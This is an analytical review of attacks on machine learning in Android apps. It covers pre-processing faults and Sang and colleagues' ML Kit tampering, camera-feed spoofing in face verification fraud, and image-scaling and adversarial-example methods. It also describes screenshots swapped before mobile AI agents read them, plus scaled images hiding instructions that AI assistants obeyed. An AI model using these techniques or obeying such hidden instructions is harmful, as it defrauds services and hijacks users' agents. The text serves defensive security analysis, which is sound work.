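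A model might compensate for a wrong rotation if it could detect one. *RotBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify how far a picture had been rotated. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL was right for 99% of upright pictures, 51% of those rotated by 90 degrees, 5% of those rotated by 180 degrees and 9% of those rotated by 270 degrees. Better models usually recognised an upside-down picture but still struggled to tell 90 degrees from 270.

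Models may still be able to use rotated images. In tests by Goswami and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the correct rotation from twelve angles for only 22% of English documents, yet it read receipts in any of the four main orientations. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) likewise found that many vision-language models could read text both upright and upside down but almost always failed to predict what upright text would look like after rotation.

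*ROSA* (2025) found a more moderate loss for ordinary photographs containing text. When the text was turned, models gave exactly the right answer about 7.7 percentage points less often, on average. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested a smaller change in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tilting 560 pictures by 30 degrees in each direction. At least one of the two tilts changed GPT-4o's answer for 15% of the pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 16%. Some of these changes may have been justified, because a tilt can affect the correct answer to a question such as whether a squirrel is climbing up.

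The evidence on resizing shows little sign of improvement. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that shrinking a picture to nine tenths of its size changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 6% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. The largest losses appear in *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), which tested nine openly available vision-language models from 2025 and 2026 on a sample of MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. The strongest version of the benchmark's "upsample" resampling distortion lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. This is a stress test, much harsher than switching between ordinary resizing methods. At its mildest setting, the same distortion lowered accuracy by only about 2 to 5 points.

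Changing a picture's shape can reduce accuracy even if every original pixel stays the same. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) placed pictures on larger white backgrounds. Extending the background in both directions reduced accuracy by at most 10%, but extending it in only one direction reduced accuracy by 5 to 18%, even though this added less white space. They attribute this to the way vision-language models divide a picture into small square patches and number their positions. A very wide or tall picture produces combinations of positions that were rare in training.

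Giving a model too few pixels can reduce accuracy even more. *ILIAS* (2025), a benchmark for models that search a large collection for pictures of the same object, tested a version of the image model SigLIP trained on pictures 512 pixels wide. It scored 18.9 out of 100 at that size but 0.1 at 224 pixels. A larger picture can help, as a version trained at 224 pixels scored 9.1 at that size and 14.1 at 384. In an Android app, a model with a fixed input size would reject such a mismatch, but software that accepts pictures of any size would not.

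Colour order seems to matter less to vision-language models than it did to older classifiers. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, swapping the colour channels lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on average, no more than removing the colour did. Flipping the pictures vertically lowered it by 10.3 points. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder questions from academic subjects, the losses were 0.0 points for swapping channels and 4.2 for flipping.

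Part of this apparent tolerance comes from the tests, because the models can sometimes guess the right option from the wording alone. Removing the pictures entirely lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. A small loss from a pre-processing error on MMMU-Pro may therefore mean that the picture was hardly needed. An app that only classifies photographs gives its model no question text to guess from, so the same error could lower its accuracy more.

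There is little direct evidence about errors in the value range. The closest comparison on MMBench is a strong reduction in brightness, which lowered the score by 1.6 points, but it darkens the picture, whereas the scaling mistake makes it paler and halves its contrast. *Tailored Transformation Invariance for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) omitted the recommended scaling for image models that detect defects in manufactured goods. Its best combination of settings scored 96.34 and the opposite combination 91.22. The combinations also differed in several other ways, one of which mattered much more than the scaling, so the scaling accounts for only part of the five-point difference. Of four earlier papers published without code, only one mentioned the scaling step, and anyone rebuilding the other three systems could easily get it wrong.

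None of these studies repeated the experiment by Qiu and colleagues on new models, so the old and new percentages cannot show exactly how much sensitivity has changed. The smallest models in *VLM-RobustBench* also have about 4 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as MobileNet v2, which has 3.5 million. Gemini 2.5 Flash's tolerance of rotated receipts is therefore no reason to expect the same from a small classifier or face detector inside an Android app.

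### Total failure, partial loss and delay

A pre-processing fault usually causes a partial loss of accuracy. If a classifier normally gets seven pictures out of ten right and a scaling mistake lowers its accuracy by 20 percentage points, it still gets five right. Someone who tries the app on two or three objects may well see nothing wrong.

Total failure means that the answers carry no useful information, even if the app keeps running. A wrong rotation can cause it, as docTR's near-zero result on turned receipts suggests. Faults outside pre-processing can also reduce accuracy to zero. Qiu and colleagues found quantized versions of MobileNet v2 and v3 with 0% accuracy, which gave invalid answers or the same answer for every picture. The pictures had been prepared correctly, and the errors arose in the software that carried out the models' calculations.

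Delay is a separate problem from accuracy, because a late answer can still be correct. Wrongly rotating a picture, swapping its colours or scaling its values normally has little effect on how long a model with a fixed input size takes to run, since the number of calculations stays the same. Resizing can affect the time if the model accepts pictures of any size. Some vision-language models divide larger pictures into more patches, so doubling a picture's width and height gives them about four times as many patches to process.

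The longest delay Qiu and colleagues measured also came from the software that runs the model. TensorFlow Lite offered a fast version of its calculations for normal use and a slow, simple version for debugging. For the quantized MobileNet v2 on a Pixel 4, the fast version took about 98 milliseconds per picture but gave useless answers. The slow version stayed within about 3% of the unquantized model's accuracy but took almost 22 seconds.

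## The study of ML Kit apps with altered pre-processing

Qiu and colleagues measured the effects of ordinary programming mistakes, which they recreated in test apps. Sang and colleagues studied whether an outsider could put similar faults into published apps. They presented their results at a workshop on secure deep learning in Melbourne in July 2023. They managed to insert their code into 81.56% of 320 ML Kit apps, but they offer much less evidence on how many of those apps then gave wrong answers, or on how an altered app would reach anyone's phone.

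### The attacker's aim and knowledge

The attacker in the study wants an app to work normally except for one machine-learning function, such as face detection or selfie segmentation, which separates a person from the background. A user of the altered app could still log in, browse and take pictures, but the app would find no face or cut out the wrong part of the picture.

Sang and colleagues assume that the attacker can download the app, edit its code and distribute a copy, but knows nothing about the structure of the model. The attacker doesn't need the training data either, because no step of the method uses it. (The paper's sentence about training data is garbled and, read literally, means that the attacker has access to it.) The earlier attacks they discuss required changing a model's structure or training a substitute for it, and they call their own method simpler and more effective.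 It is clearly simpler, but they did not run any other attack on the same apps, so it is unknown whether it is more effective.

The method targets the input object in which an ML Kit app describes each picture. The attacker edits the app so that this object records the wrong width, height or rotation. The library then misreads the picture, and the model f receives g′(x) instead of the correctly pre-processed picture g(x). The attacker can ignore the weights and layers of f, because any model trained on upright, undistorted pictures depends on g to supply such pictures.

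A wrong rotation value makes the library turn the picture the wrong way, or not at all. A wrong width can garble it completely. A raw frame stores its brightness values in one long line, so in a frame w pixels wide, the pixel in row r and column c is at position r·w + c, counting from zero. If the app records a smaller width w′, the library starts reading row r at position r·w′, which is r·(w − w′) pixels too early. With a true width of 640 and a recorded width of 600, the error is 40 pixels in the second row and 640 pixels, a full row, in the seventeenth. A vertical edge, such as the side of a face, becomes a slanted line that wraps around the picture. Android bitmaps carry their own dimensions, so a wrong recorded width may do less damage there. Sang and colleagues do not report results for raw frames and bitmaps separately.

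This attack is simple, but unlike a backdoor, a wrong rotation value applies to every picture, and the attacker cannot choose the model's output. Someone could use it to stop an app from finding faces, but not to make the app mistake one particular person for another.

Obfuscation does little to prevent the attack, because ML Kit is a shared library. Apps that use the same version contain much the same image-handling code, so what an attacker learns from one app helps with the next. The researchers conclude that obfuscation cannot affect their attack, although names and some of the logic differ between versions. This conclusion is too strong, because they dealt only with apps that had simple encryption or none and could not directly edit apps with more complex encryption. They also don't report how many of the 320 apps used obfuscation, so readers can't compare the success rate for those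 apps with the rate for the rest.

### From 1,046 apps to 261

Before attacking any apps, the researchers studied 394 apps collected by earlier research projects to find out which pre-processing steps are common. They found three: resizing the picture, for example to 480 by 360 pixels; rotating it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees; and dividing the colour values by 255. Most of the apps used ML Kit. Of those, 90.32% used its face detection, 5.76% its selfie segmentation and 3.22% its barcode recognition. If the apps they later attacked had a similar mix, the 81.56% figure mostly reflects face detection.

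They then downloaded 1,046 apps from Google Play, in categories whose apps often work with pictures, such as medicine, cars and finance. The table shows how they narrowed these down to the apps they altered.

| Group | Apps | Share of the group above |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from Google Play | 1,046 | |
| Contained LiteRT | 517 | 49% |
| Also used ML Kit | 320 | 62% |
| Researchers inserted their code | 261 | 81.56% |

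Nearly half of the downloaded apps contained LiteRT, compared with about 1% of all apps on Google Play according to AppBrain, so the sample represents apps that work with pictures, not the store as a whole.

The 261 altered apps make up about half of the 517 LiteRT apps, but this is not a success rate because the researchers never tried the attack on the 197 apps without ML Kit. Those apps run custom models, and their pre-processing can differ from one app to the next. Sang and colleagues leave them to future work. An attacker who studied one of these apps individually might well manage to alter it, but the study provides no estimate of how often this would work.

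They don't break down the 59 failures among the ML Kit apps. They mention that some apps could not be installed after the alteration, for example because of strong encryption. It is unclear whether they counted these apps among the 59 failures or the 261 successes.

### What the 81.56% measures

The abstract states that 81.56% of the ML Kit apps "can be successfully attacked". The results section is more precise: the researchers successfully inserted malicious code into that share of the apps. For the attack to do any harm, the altered copy must also install and run, and the function must then give bad results. The share of ML Kit apps on which the whole attack works is therefore

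p = a · b · c

where a is the share that the attacker can edit, b the share of edited copies that install and run, and c the share of running copies in which the function fails. The study measures only a, which is 0.8156. If b were 0.95 and c were 0.9, the attack would work on 70% of the apps. If they were 0.8 and 0.6, it would work on 39%. These values are illustrations, but the published results are compatible with either pair.

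The value of c could be lower than 1 for ordinary reasons. An app may include ML Kit without calling it, for instance because the developer abandoned a feature. A barcode reader may work better on a rotated image than a face detector does. An altered rotation value can also be correct by chance when the user holds the phone at a certain angle.

As evidence on c, Sang and colleagues present screenshots from two apps, one with face detection and the other with selfie segmentation, for which one of them posed. Neither function worked after they changed the rotation. They also report testing a random selection of the altered apps and finding that a majority could not work normally, whatever the input. They don't say how many apps they selected, how many pictures they tried or what they counted as a failure.

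Two failures would be weak evidence of how often altered apps fail, even if the researchers had drawn both apps at random. If a share c of all altered apps fails, the chance that two random ones both fail is c². This chance is still 5% when c is only 0.22, so a test at the conventional 5% level could not rule out that more than three quarters of the altered apps keep working. The evidence is weaker still because the researchers chose these two apps as examples.

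The study also has no labelled test set, which is a collection of pictures with known correct answers. Without one, it cannot give the loss of accuracy,

ΔA = A(g) − A(g′)

where A(g) is the share of correct answers with the original pre-processing and A(g′) the share with the altered version. The missing experiment would not be large. With 200 photographs of faces, a researcher could estimate the share that an app detects to within about seven percentage points, and a second set without faces would show whether the alteration causes false alarms. Repeating the test with the phone upright and sideways would cover the cases in which the wrong rotation value happens to be right.

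It is still plausible that the alteration badly damages face detection. Google's own guide tells developers to supply the correct rotation, and Qiu and colleagues found large performance losses when they rotated pictures by 90 degrees. But they tested image classifiers, so their percentages cannot be used to estimate the loss for ML Kit's face detector.

Sang and colleagues tested delay in a separate experiment. They altered Google's sample code for face detection and ran it on a test phone, so that differences between apps would not affect the result. Detection took longer as they increased the width and height. The experiment shows that the attack can slow down a simple app, but the researchers did not time any of the 261 altered apps from Google Play. A delay would matter more in an app that follows a face through live video than in one that checks a single photograph.

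The study did not test altered colour scaling, even though division by 255 was one of the three common steps. It describes changes only to width, height and rotation, probably because ML Kit's input object has no setting for the range of colour values. To change that range, an attacker would have to alter the library's internal code or choose an app whose developer had written the scaling step. The losses from value-range errors in the previous section are therefore not evidence about this attack. Sang and colleagues expect their approach to work on language models, since apps must prepare text too, but they tested only apps that work with images.

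### How later surveys report the result

Later accounts largely omit the distinction between inserting code and causing failures. In a table of attack studies, Tsiatsikas and colleagues (May 2026) list the method as having "81.56% success" on 320 ML Kit apps, and in the text they describe the same apps as successfully compromised. A reader could easily conclude that face detection failed in four out of five apps.

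The figures in that table are not comparable. For DeepPayload, the table gives the trigger detector's accuracy on photographs for one symbol (93.5%), rather than the share of apps that still ran after the attack (46.6%). For the battery-draining attack, it gives a percentage of battery use. The figure for pre-processing manipulation is based on edited apps rather than photographs, so its closeness to DeepPayload's figure does not show that the two attacks are similarly effective.

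Tsiatsikas and colleagues included only studies whose quantitative results support their authors' claims. The study by Sang and colleagues meets this standard for the claim that the code can be inserted into most ML Kit apps, but not for the claim about accuracy.

Huang and colleagues (July 2026) describe the attack without repeating the percentage. They credit Sang and colleagues with introducing it and name that study as the only example of its class. They also say the attack manipulates the scaling of colour values, which the study does not describe. The survey should not count as independent confirmation of the study, because Yujin Huang, the survey's first author, is also the study's second author.

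Neither survey's table of attacks shows that another group has repeated the experiment. Someone may still have tried, since Huang and colleagues list only representative works, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched a single database for articles published up to December 2025. A repetition would also be useful because the apps in the study are now more than three years old, and both ML Kit and the apps' defences may have changed.

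### Getting an altered copy onto a phone

An altered app can do harm only if someone installs it, and the attack Sang and colleagues describe relies on third-party stores, which neither Google nor the app's developer runs, to distribute it. They call repackaging one of the methods attackers use most, citing a 2021 review of malware detection. They also claim that most of these stores seldom check apps, citing four works published between 2011 and 2017. They did not upload anything themselves (doing so would have been unethical), so their experiment does not show whether a store would have accepted an altered copy.

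Huang and colleagues are much more sceptical. They write that changing a model's input or repackaging an app is "impracticable and detectable" once the app is on a user's device. They give no measurements in their discussion of the problem, and the claim that these attacks are impracticable needs a separate answer from the claim that they are detectable.

Android's signature rule for updates makes repackaging impractical against an app that is already installed, unless the attacker persuades the user to remove the genuine app first. But Sang and colleagues have in mind people who install the app for the first time, and the rule does not protect them. Huang and colleagues are also not quite consistent on this point. They consider attacks on the model often more practical than attacks on the input, because anyone can modify the model in a copy of the app they control. But an attacker can easily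 modify the pre-processing code in that copy too, and has the same difficulty in both cases getting other people to use it.

An app or a server can detect repackaging by checking the app's signature, as some apps did in the DeepPayload experiment. Ordinary users do not compare signing keys, and antivirus programs missed the altered apps in that experiment. Those apps contained changed models, so the result may not apply to changed program code, which antivirus programs probably examine more closely.

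The scenario is also less likely because someone who can get a modified banking or photo app onto a stranger's phone could use it to steal passwords or messages, which is more profitable than making face detection fail. Sabotage would make sense mainly when the attacker benefits from the failure itself, for example by damaging a competitor's reputation or disabling a safety function. It may also attract less attention than theft, since an app that only processes images incorrectly needs no new permissions and sends no data to the attacker.

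Data on how common repackaged copies are would help settle the question, but the available figures do not measure this directly. According to daily.dev's summary of a March 2026 Google announcement, Google found malware to be 90 times more prevalent in sideloaded sources, meaning those outside official app stores, than on Google Play. This ratio does not give the absolute risk. The rate in sideloaded sources would be about one in 1,100 if one in 100,000 Google Play apps were malicious, and about one in 110 if one in 10,000 were. Malware and repackaged apps also overlap only partly, since much malware is original and many modified apps only remove advertisements or unlock features. Google has an interest in the comparison because it used the figure to justify new restrictions.

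A second figure suggests an upper limit on the share of installs that are repackaged apps. Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source, with a side door* (2026) reports that, according to Google, apps registered under its new verification scheme account for more than 99% of Android installs worldwide. If that count is right and excludes altered copies of registered apps, unregistered apps make up less than 1% of installs, and repackaged apps are only part of that. The limit is uncertain because Google may have counted apps by name, in which case a copy that kept the original's name would appear as registered. It is also unclear how well Google can count installs on phones that don't use its services. Android has so many installs that even a share below 1% can include many victims.

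### Android's developer verification

Google has begun to close the route the study depends on. Under its developer verification scheme, developers must prove their identity to Google and register each app. UA.News' *Google to verify Android app developers worldwide from January 2027* reports that registration normally requires a government identity document and a $25 fee. When an app is installed, a system service on the phone checks whether it belongs to a verified developer.

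Google (2025) announced that from September 2026, every app installed on a certified device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand would have to come from a verified developer. Certified devices are essentially phones that Google has approved to run its own apps and services. The requirement took effect on 30 September 2026, but at first covered only installations from seven stores. *Android developer verification*, by Matthew Forsythe (2026), the Google director responsible for the safety of Android apps, lists these as Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store and the stores of Honor, OPPO, Transsion, vivo and Xiaomi.

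Early reports suggested a wider effect. Infobae's *Android comienza a bloquear APK no verificados en varios países* (2026), published three days after the start, mentions users who had trouble installing legitimate apps from the code-sharing site GitHub and from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps. Google's description is probably the better guide to the intended scope, but some phones may have applied the check more broadly.

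As of November 2026, Google plans to extend the scheme to all countries from January 2027, according to Help Net Security. It will again start with the seven stores, then expand to every source of apps over several months. UA.News reports that Google's instructions to developers indicate the system should be fully in operation by 1 March 2027. In late 2026, a user in Germany or Kenya can still download an altered app from a website without this check.

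Once the check applies, it should stop the simplest form of the attack. Infobae explains that Android may treat the copy as a different app because it has a new signature, and may fail to connect it with a verified developer. The attacker then cannot rely on the original developer's registration, and the copy cannot be installed through the normal process. This matters most in participating third-party stores, where the phone makes the check even if the store's staff would have missed the alteration.

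Registration does not involve judging what the app does. An attacker could rename the copy and register it as their own app. Google would then have a name and an identity document, and Forsythe says the purpose of the scheme is to remove anonymity. This deters people who expect an investigation, but it is less of a deterrent to those who can use someone else's identity.

Google also offers students and hobbyists accounts that require neither a fee nor an identity document, and it raised the limit on these accounts from 20 to 50 authorised devices. That is far too few for the mass distribution that Sang and colleagues imagine, but it could be enough for a targeted attack on a small group.

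Users can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls the advanced flow. *Google Rolling Out Android Sideloading Restrictions Globally In January 2027* describes the steps: the user turns on Android's developer settings, allows apps from unverified developers, goes through checks for signs of coercion and waits 24 hours. The delay hinders a fraudster who phones a victim and demands that they install something immediately. It is a smaller obstacle for people who look for modified apps, perhaps to get paid features for free. They expect an unfamiliar signature and have already accepted the risk, so an attacker could hide a change to the pre-processing in the kind of modified app they want.

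Google's check covers only certified devices with Android 8 or later, and elbalad.news' *جوجل تقلب عالم أندرويد رأسا على عقب* lists China and Russia as markets where it does not apply. The assumption that users install altered apps from third-party stores is therefore likely to remain more realistic in those two countries than in countries where the check applies.

The scheme also does little against people who alter apps on their own phones. For example, a driver could silence a drowsiness warning by making the app miss his face. He would not need to distribute the altered app through a store or trick anyone into installing it. Forsythe confirms that people can still install unregistered apps from a connected computer with Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool. The only remaining obstacles would then be any checks made by the app and its server.

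## False camera feeds, crafted images and swapped screenshots

In the study of altered ML Kit apps, the victim is the phone's user, who has to install an altered copy for the attack to work. Other attacks on a model's input have a different victim. When someone tries to open a bank account in another person's name by getting the app to accept a false face, the target is the bank that relies on the result. Like a driver who silences his own drowsiness warning, this user controls the phone and does not need to distribute an altered app.

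How practical an attack is depends partly on whether the user is the victim or the attacker. In their survey, Huang and colleagues call control over a model's input a strong assumption, because users normally decide what their apps receive. This objection is fair when the user is the victim, since the attacker then needs some way to interfere. *PHYjacking*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, describes a malicious app that misleads people into presenting a face or fingerprint to their own phone. The assumption is reasonable when the user is the attacker, because the person who wants to falsify the input already controls it.

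### False camera feeds

Many apps check a customer's identity with a short video of the face. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023) examines a popular design in which the phone takes the pictures and a trusted server verifies them. In simplified form, the server accepts the customer if

s(f(g(x)), f(g(r))) ≥ t

where x is the new picture, r a reference photograph of the account holder, s a measure of how alike the two results are, and t the lowest score the operator accepts. With a false camera feed, the attacker replaces x with a prepared recording x′. The pre-processing g and the model f stay as they were. If x′ shows the account holder's face, the score is high, and rightly so, because the faces do match. The operator's mistake is to assume that x′ came from the camera a moment ago.

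Many systems therefore add a liveness check, which may ask the person to blink or turn their head. If a generated video passes this check, the software has wrongly accepted an artificial movement as a live one. But a genuine recording of the right person blinking could also pass, without any model being wrong about what the video shows.

South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* relays Shanghai prosecutors' account of a fraud that became public in March 2021. A criminal group bought personal data and high-definition photographs on an online black market, then used an app to turn the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. One suspect said that the phone's camera did not start during the facial recognition check, and that the government's system received the prepared video instead. The false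 identities allowed the group's shell company to issue fake tax invoices. Prosecutors charged two people, who had been operating since 2018.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, recorded the case in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to a copy of the entry, *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, the attackers used customised low-end phones and a virtual camera, which is software that passes off a recording as the camera's picture. The attackers therefore needed control only of their own phones.

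Accounts of the case differ on how much the group earned. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the two people fraudulently collected $77 million. But prosecutors gave 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million, as the value of the invoices. The value of a fake invoice is not what its seller earns. The South China Morning Post reports only that the group earned "millions of yuan". AVID also files the case under adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes calculated to make a model fail. That label fits poorly, because the attackers wanted the face recognition to work and find the match.

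According to the 2023 study of face verification, earlier research also concentrated on whether the models could withstand adversarial attacks, while the design of the rest of the procedure was not well understood. The study sets out four properties that a secure system should have: a reliable environment on the phone, a secure camera, a reliable liveness check and consistent data. A false feed means the camera is not secure, and a more accurate face-recognition model would not fix that.

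App developers often get face verification as a ready-made software kit, so one weak design can affect many apps. In *The Living Dead*, Wang, Luo and Lau (2023) analysed 18 such kits for Android and looked for attacks that don't need a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation of a person). *Living a Lie* (2024) distinguishes three typical designs with different levels of security and shows how some of them pass on the result after the liveness check. If the phone decides that a live person is present and only reports this to the server, a dishonest user may be able to forge the report and skip the video. That would be tampering with the output h rather than input manipulation, but the bank would suffer the same loss.

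More recent cases are smaller or come from laboratories. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform. He stole 15,996 yuan and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. The machine-written summary leaves out whether he replaced the camera feed or held a screen in front of the camera, so the case is only indirect evidence about false feeds.

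In December 2025, *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reported a newer ATLAS case in which testers passed a mobile identity check by combining face-swapping with a virtual camera. They worked in a test environment for iProov, a biometrics company with a commercial interest in the problem. In August 2026, *Researchers detail an Android toolkit that feeds fake video* (ID Tech Wire, 2026) summarised research by the news site Cybernews on software that can feed photographs, recordings or a live stream into an identity check. The software runs on rooted phones, whose owners have removed Android's usual restrictions, and can also falsify the phone's hardware signature and location. The researchers found no evidence of widespread use against real services. These reports show that false feeds remain possible, but none gives the share of attempts that succeed or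 the total losses.

### Images that change when the app shrinks them

An attacker can also supply a picture that turns into a different one during pre-processing, without tampering with the camera. This works if the app shrinks pictures by reading a few pixels and skipping the rest. In the following grid, 200 stands for a bright pixel and 20 for a dark one. An app that reduces it from 6 by 6 pixels to 2 by 2 might read only the middle pixel of each 3-by-3 block, shown in bold.

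| Row | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | **20** | 200 | 200 | **200** | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 200 | **200** | 200 | 200 | **20** | 200 |
| 6 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

A person sees a bright square with two specks, but the model receives a strong chequered pattern, with 20 and 200 in the first row and 200 and 20 in the second. If the app averaged each block instead, a block with a speck would become (8 · 200 + 20)/9 = 180, and the model would receive an almost evenly bright picture.

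The altered pixels become harder to see as the picture gets larger. When an app shrinks a photograph of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels to 224 by 224, each new pixel stands for 18 · 13.5 = 243 old ones. If the app reads only one old pixel for each new one, the attacker needs to change at most 0.4% of the photograph. If the app uses bilinear resampling without smoothing the photograph first, it blends four neighbouring pixels for each new one, and the share rises to about 1.6%.

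Xiao and colleagues described these image-scaling attacks in 2019. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues traced them to a mismatch between the spacing of a resizing method's samples and the width of the area each sample covers. The attack does not depend on the model, because the picture changes before the model receives it. However, the attacker has to know the resizing method and the output size. For an on-device model, both are in the app package, the method in the code and the size usually in the model file.

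The exact pixels must also reach the app's resizing step unchanged. A poster is unreliable because a camera would record the pattern at a different size and angle, and a messenger that compresses or resizes the file may also destroy it. The most likely targets are apps that accept image files. A dishonest user could upload a crafted file to get past an automatic check. An attacker could also send one to a stranger, who might open it in an app that analyses pictures.

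In 2025, the security company Trail of Bits applied the idea to AI assistants. Its pictures contained text that became readable only after the assistant's software had shrunk them, and the model then treated the text as an instruction. The affected products included Google Assistant on an Android phone and several ways of using Google's Gemini models on a computer. A small image classifier in an app does not follow written instructions, so the worst result there would be a wrong category.

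### Adversarial examples in published apps

An adversarial example does not depend on careless resizing. The attacker takes a picture x that the model classifies correctly and adds a change δ that is too small for a person to notice:

x′ = x + δ, with no value in δ larger than ε

Attackers usually find a harmful perturbation δ by calculating which direction to change each pixel to increase the model's error. On-device models normally lack the training operations needed for this calculation, so attackers must either restore those operations or use a substitute model.

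In their 2021 study of shared models, Huang and colleagues used public models as substitutes to attack 10 apps whose models were adapted from MobileNet. For each app, they collected 10 pictures from the internet, used 11 attack methods to work out changes on the public original, and gave the altered pictures to the app's model. They report that all 10 apps were successfully attacked, in the sense that each model misclassified at least one crafted picture, but on average only 23% of the pictures worked. When the researchers prepared the changes on a randomly chosen public model instead, the average was 7%.

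Models that had changed least from the public version were the easiest to fool. For a skin-cancer model that was 98.46% similar to its original, the average success rate was 57%, while for a model that detects spoiled fruit, with a similarity of 29.79%, it was 4%. (The text of the paper gives 8% as the lowest average, but its table of results contains two lower ones.)

Even the 57% may be too high. For the skin-cancer model, 10 of the 11 methods had the same success rate, 30%, when the researchers used a random public model. For a model that identifies Pokémon characters, all 11 had a rate of 20%. Such different methods are unlikely to match this closely by chance. A simpler explanation is that the models misclassified two or three of the ten pictures even without alterations. The results don't include accuracy on unaltered pictures, so they can't rule this out. If so, the crafted changes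 caused only about half of the skin-cancer model's errors.

The next study, *Smart App Attack*, tested more apps. The survey by Huang and colleagues reports that the attack succeeded against 38 (72%) of 53 Android apps whose developers had adapted an existing model to a new task. The attack identifies the public model and how the developer adapted it, builds a similar model that makes only a yes-or-no decision, and uses that model to calculate the changes to the picture. The 72% is a share of apps, not pictures, and does not cover apps whose developers trained a model from scratch.

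Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) used a broader sample in *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*. They searched 62,583 apps, found 960 on-device models in 568 of them, and had 245 left after removing duplicates. Of these, 177 were unprotected, 60 were encrypted and 8 ran on software that was not publicly available. Existing attack methods worked directly on only 16 of the 245 models (6.53%). With the researchers' own tool, the number rose to 116 (47.35%).

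Most of this increase came from finding out how the apps use their models, not from a stronger kind of δ. Deng and colleagues' tool recovers encrypted models while the app runs, determines what input each model takes and what its outputs mean, and trains a substitute when it can't access the model. Developers therefore have reason not to rely on the low first figure, which mainly reflects missing information that a patient attacker can obtain. Still, 129 models, more than half, withstood the improved attack. Quantization also helped a little, as success rates were generally 5–10% lower on quantized models than on their unquantized versions.

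Deng and colleagues realistically assume that the attacker can take apart a copy of the app on their own phone, but can only send pictures to the victim's app and cannot change anything on the victim's phone. The attack therefore doesn't need an altered copy of the app, but the assumption doesn't explain why the victim would give the picture to the app. A person who checks a mole photographs their own skin, so a stranger has no chance to add δ before the app processes the photo. Attackers have more opportunity with apps that process files from other people and apps whose users gain from a wrong answer.

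### Why the attacker needs the app's pre-processing

The attacker chooses the picture x′, but the model receives g(x′). A change that fools the model when someone feeds it numbers directly may disappear or grow on its way through the app. To find the right change to the picture, the attacker has to take both steps into account:

∂ℓ/∂x = ∂ℓ/∂z · ∂z/∂x, where z = g(x)

The first factor measures how the model's error ℓ changes with the prepared numbers z, and it depends on the model. The second measures how those numbers change with the original pixels, and it depends only on the pre-processing.

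Suppose an app shrinks a picture by averaging blocks of 10 by 10 pixels and then converts each average v to v/127.5 − 1. To change one of the model's input values by 0.02, the attacker has to change a block's average brightness by 0.02 · 127.5 = 2.55 levels out of 255. Changing only one pixel by that amount would move the average by about 0.026 levels and have almost no effect. An attacker who wrongly assumed that the app calculates v/255 would change the average by 5.1 levels, which is twice as much as needed and easier to notice. If the app rotates the picture by 90 degrees, a change calculated for the upright picture ends up in the wrong places.

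Deng and colleagues explain that this information is in the app's code, not the model file, so their tool has to trace the code backwards from the point where the app runs the model. Attack software is normally written in Python, so the attacker must also translate the app's Java code for steps such as rescaling.

*TIM* (2024) presents a tool that automates this work for security testing. The tool takes a whole app and reconstructs a version of the model that supports the calculations used in training, along with the code that prepares the input and interprets the output. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, it reconstructs this code using program slicing, which extracts only the instructions that affect a chosen piece of data. The tool converted 100 different models from commercial apps, and *TIM* reports that the reconstruction is highly accurate.

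*Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) appears to be an earlier version of this work. Wu, Liang and colleagues also reconstructed the models and their input code, and they found robustness problems in 56% of the 100 commercial models they tested. They present their tool as a help to app stores, which otherwise have trouble testing models inside apps automatically. Their result looks similar to the 47.35% from Deng and colleagues, but the two groups used different models and tests, so neither figure confirms the other.

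The need to recover g gives developers some protection, because the attacker has to reconstruct every custom step. This protection is weak, though, since the code is in the package and tools can now extract much of it automatically. The attacker also only has to recover g once per app version, and can then craft as many pictures as needed.

### Screenshots replaced before an AI agent reads them

For an AI agent that operates a phone, the raw input x is the screen. The user gives the agent a task, such as sending a message to a friend. The agent takes a screenshot, a vision-language model decides what to do next, and the agent taps or types, then takes another screenshot. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, tested five open-source agents that work this way. All five run on a computer connected to the phone through Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool, so their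 models are not on-device, but their input still comes from the phone.

Four of the agents (AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3 and Open-AutoGLM) save the screenshot as a file in storage that other apps can access, then copy it to the computer. The researchers measured a gap of 50 to 500 milliseconds between these steps, with an average of about 210. During that time, a malicious app with permission to use the shared storage can alter the picture. The phone's screen looks normal throughout, so the user doesn't see the altered picture that the model receives. This is a familiar weakness in ordinary software, where a program creates or checks a file and later uses it, assuming that nothing has changed in the meantime.

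The replacement worked in 19 of 20 trials against AppAgent and in all 20 against each of the other three. It failed against the fifth agent, MobA, which sends the screenshot straight to the computer without saving it on the phone. The paper's text calls MobA immune, but its overview table lists the attack as less feasible. For a developer, the most useful result is that the way the screenshot was transferred made the difference, since MobA used the same model as AppAgent and AppAgentX, GPT-4o.

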